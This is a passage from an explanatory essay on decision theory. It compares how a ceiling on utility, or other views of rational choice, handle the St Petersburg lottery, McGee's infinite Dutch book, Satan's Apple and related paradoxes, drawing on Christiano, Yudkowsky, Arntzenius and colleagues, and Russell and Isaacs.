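Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the original. But it pays 1 with probability 1/4 (half of 1/2), 3 with probability 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on up the list, and it pays nothing half the time. These are the same probabilities as in the original lottery, so the agent must prefer that lottery to itself.

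Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, though he adds that we may not get to reject them, because they depend on what someone prefers. He finds the alternatives worse. If all infinitely valuable lotteries are incomparable, an agent who has one gains nothing from an extra dollar in every possible outcome. If she ignores small probabilities, she can improve every part of a finite lottery and like it less. He also argues that the contradictions get worse for someone who recognises both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes.

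Several commenters reject a different assumption, that the agent must have preferences about every lottery anyone can describe. Unbounded utility causes no trouble if she considers extreme outcomes sufficiently unlikely. A comment on the LessWrong post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of an agent who values every planet at one unit and believes the universe contains exactly n planets with probability 1/2ⁿ. Her utility has no ceiling, but its expected value is only 2. Someone with these beliefs would doubt that Ivan could pay his larger debts. This is a sensible attitude to real casinos, but it leaves open what she should do if Ivan can pay.

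### What a ceiling on utility would cure

With a ceiling on what money is worth to her, Lin can put a price on her ticket. If no sum is worth more to her than $1,024, the first ten tosses contribute $1 each and all longer runs together add another $1, so she should pay up to $11. Raising the ceiling to 2⁴⁰ dollars (over $1 trillion) raises this only to $41. With the $1,024 ceiling, if B's coin takes ten tosses or more, B is worth $1,024 and she will gladly make the swap.

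Bill's problem disappears too. Suppose wins and losses beyond $1,000 make no further difference to him. Taking bet 9 would then lose him $766 if tails first came on toss 8 and gain him the equivalent of $1,000 if it first came on toss 9. The loss is twice as likely as the gain, so he should refuse. His best plan is to take only the first eight bets.

Any other upper and lower bounds on his utility would also give him a best plan. However many tosses the coin takes, his payoff depends on only two of his decisions. Two plans that agree about the first hundred bets can therefore differ in outcome only after a run of about a hundred heads, and because his utility is bounded, such an unlikely difference barely changes his expected utility. His expected utility is therefore continuous, and his set of plans, like Eve's, is compact, so one of the plans must be best. Eve's plans, however, involve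 no chance, and two that agree on her first million decisions can still differ in whether she keeps the Garden.

Limiting each day's prize is enough to stop the gambles from being favourable to Pruss's player every day. If no prize can be worth more than 1,000 units, then from day 11 on, each gamble is worth less than the half unit the player gives up to take it.

| Case | Decisions | Is utility unbounded? | Is a maximum missing? | Does bounding utility remove the problem? |
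|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg ticket | one | yes | no | yes |
| Lin's journey | two | yes | no | yes |
| McGee's bets | infinitely many, or one choice of a whole set | yes | yes | yes |
| Pruss's daily gamble | infinitely many | yes | yes | yes |
| Satan's Apple | infinitely many, or one choice of a whole set | no | yes | no |
| Bounded waiting offer | infinitely many | no | yes | no |

But a ceiling doesn't protect an agent from every infinite Dutch book. Arntzenius and colleagues describe the archangel Gabriel, who believes that God is equally likely to pick any one of infinitely many planets, so that each has an infinitesimal chance. For every n, Satan offers a bet on which Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and otherwise receives 1/2ⁿ dollars. Each bet looks favourable, but if Gabriel takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others.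 The stakes never exceed $2, but Gabriel is exposed because his probabilities aren't countably additive, meaning that the chances of the separate planets don't add up to the chance that God picks one of them.

Lopez-Wild thinks that Gabriel's loss reveals irrationality and Bill's doesn't. In his view, an infinite Dutch book counts against someone only if the expected values of the finite collections converge to the expected value of the whole. Nobody can construct an infinite book that meets this condition against an agent whose probabilities are countably additive, so Gabriel could have avoided his loss by having better beliefs. Arntzenius and colleagues treat Gabriel like Bill, as someone who has no best set of bets to choose.

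### Whether rationality requires a ceiling

Krishnaswami takes McGee to have proved that utility must be bounded to avoid Dutch books. He concludes from this that the badness of an outcome can't simply be the sum of what each person suffers, because with enough people that sum would exceed any bound. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he argues that choosing by expected value makes sense only if choices that are each good add up to a good result. A bound on utility ensures this in McGee's case. He allows that people may have unbounded preferences, but says they can't then insist that the ordinary methods of decision theory still work for them.

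McGee himself was less sure. As Lopez-Wild quotes him, he held that with infinitely many bets and an unbounded utility scale "no rational plan of action is available". Yet Russell and Isaacs quote a passage from the same paper in which he calls it "altogether unreasonable" to suppose that our utilities ought to be bounded. If they were bounded, the utility added by each further thousand years of happiness would have to shrink towards zero. A thousand years of bliss far enough in the future would then be worth less to you than a Snickers bar today. McGee found it hard to believe that rationality requires this.

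Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point with gambles, using the example of Methuselah. For any chance, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a dollar for certain. If the chance is one in a million, those years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. Smaller chances require larger multiples, so his utilities have no upper bound. His preferences look coherent, and Arntzenius and colleagues want a decision theory that can accommodate them.

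Yudkowsky says he would never decline more fun, whatever amount he already had. A commenter replies that a ceiling on utility doesn't require him to, since bounded utility can keep rising for ever. His stronger objection is about risk. Near a ceiling, he would have to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a very large amount of fun to a 49.99 per cent chance of an unimaginably larger one, and he considers those the wrong values. He also denies that McGee's bets show that utility must have a ceiling. As with the rising offer, he sees no reason why the choice that is best for every finite list of bets must also be best for the infinite list, so he would take some huge finite number of bets and stop.

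Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, count another drawback of ceilings against the views they call timid. If there is a limit to how good the world as a whole can be, the value of helping someone today depends on how close the world already is to that limit. What happened in remote parts of space and time, where we can change nothing, can then affect what we ought to do. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives a more personal reason for being content with a limit. When its author imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each improvement seems to him smaller than the last, as if he were approaching an optimum. Someone whose imagined utopias kept improving by equal amounts would not have this reason to accept a limit.

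Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that Ivan's profit has little to do with any one person's unbounded utility. Suppose he divides each bet so that each person stands to lose only $1. Bet 2 then goes to four people, who each stand to lose $1 or win $2.25. Everyone has a favourable bet with small stakes, and Ivan still makes a dollar for certain. The argument requires each person's utility to be proportional to money over these small sums, because the later bets offer barely more than $2 for each dollar at risk, but a person's utility can be proportional over small sums and still be bounded. The argument shows that an infinite group can lose money when each member bets sensibly. It doesn't show that one person with bounded utility could be led into the same loss, and Bill, whose utility is bounded, couldn't be.

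Lin may also need less than a ceiling on utility. Russell and Isaacs show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle excludes any endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, might prefer any chance of the aquarium to the certainty of the park. No ordinary utility scale, bounded or not, can represent this preference, but it never leads her to make a wasted journey. Even so, Russell and Isaacs are unsure of the principle, because it rules out Methuselah's preferences and they can find nothing wrong with them.

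The two sides are strongest on different cases. A ceiling on utility explains the St Petersburg ticket and Lin's journey. Both involve finitely many decisions and no maximum is missing, so a missing maximum can't explain them. A ceiling doesn't explain Satan's Apple or the offer that rises for as long as you wait. Krishnaswami concedes this about waiting and adds a second requirement, such as discounting the future, to deal with it. The account given by Yudkowsky and by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne covers both Satan's Apple and the rising offer, and also explains why Bill and Pruss's player needn't accept every favourable bet. But for Bill and Pruss's player the maximum is missing only because the stakes have no limit, so a ceiling explains their trouble at least as well.
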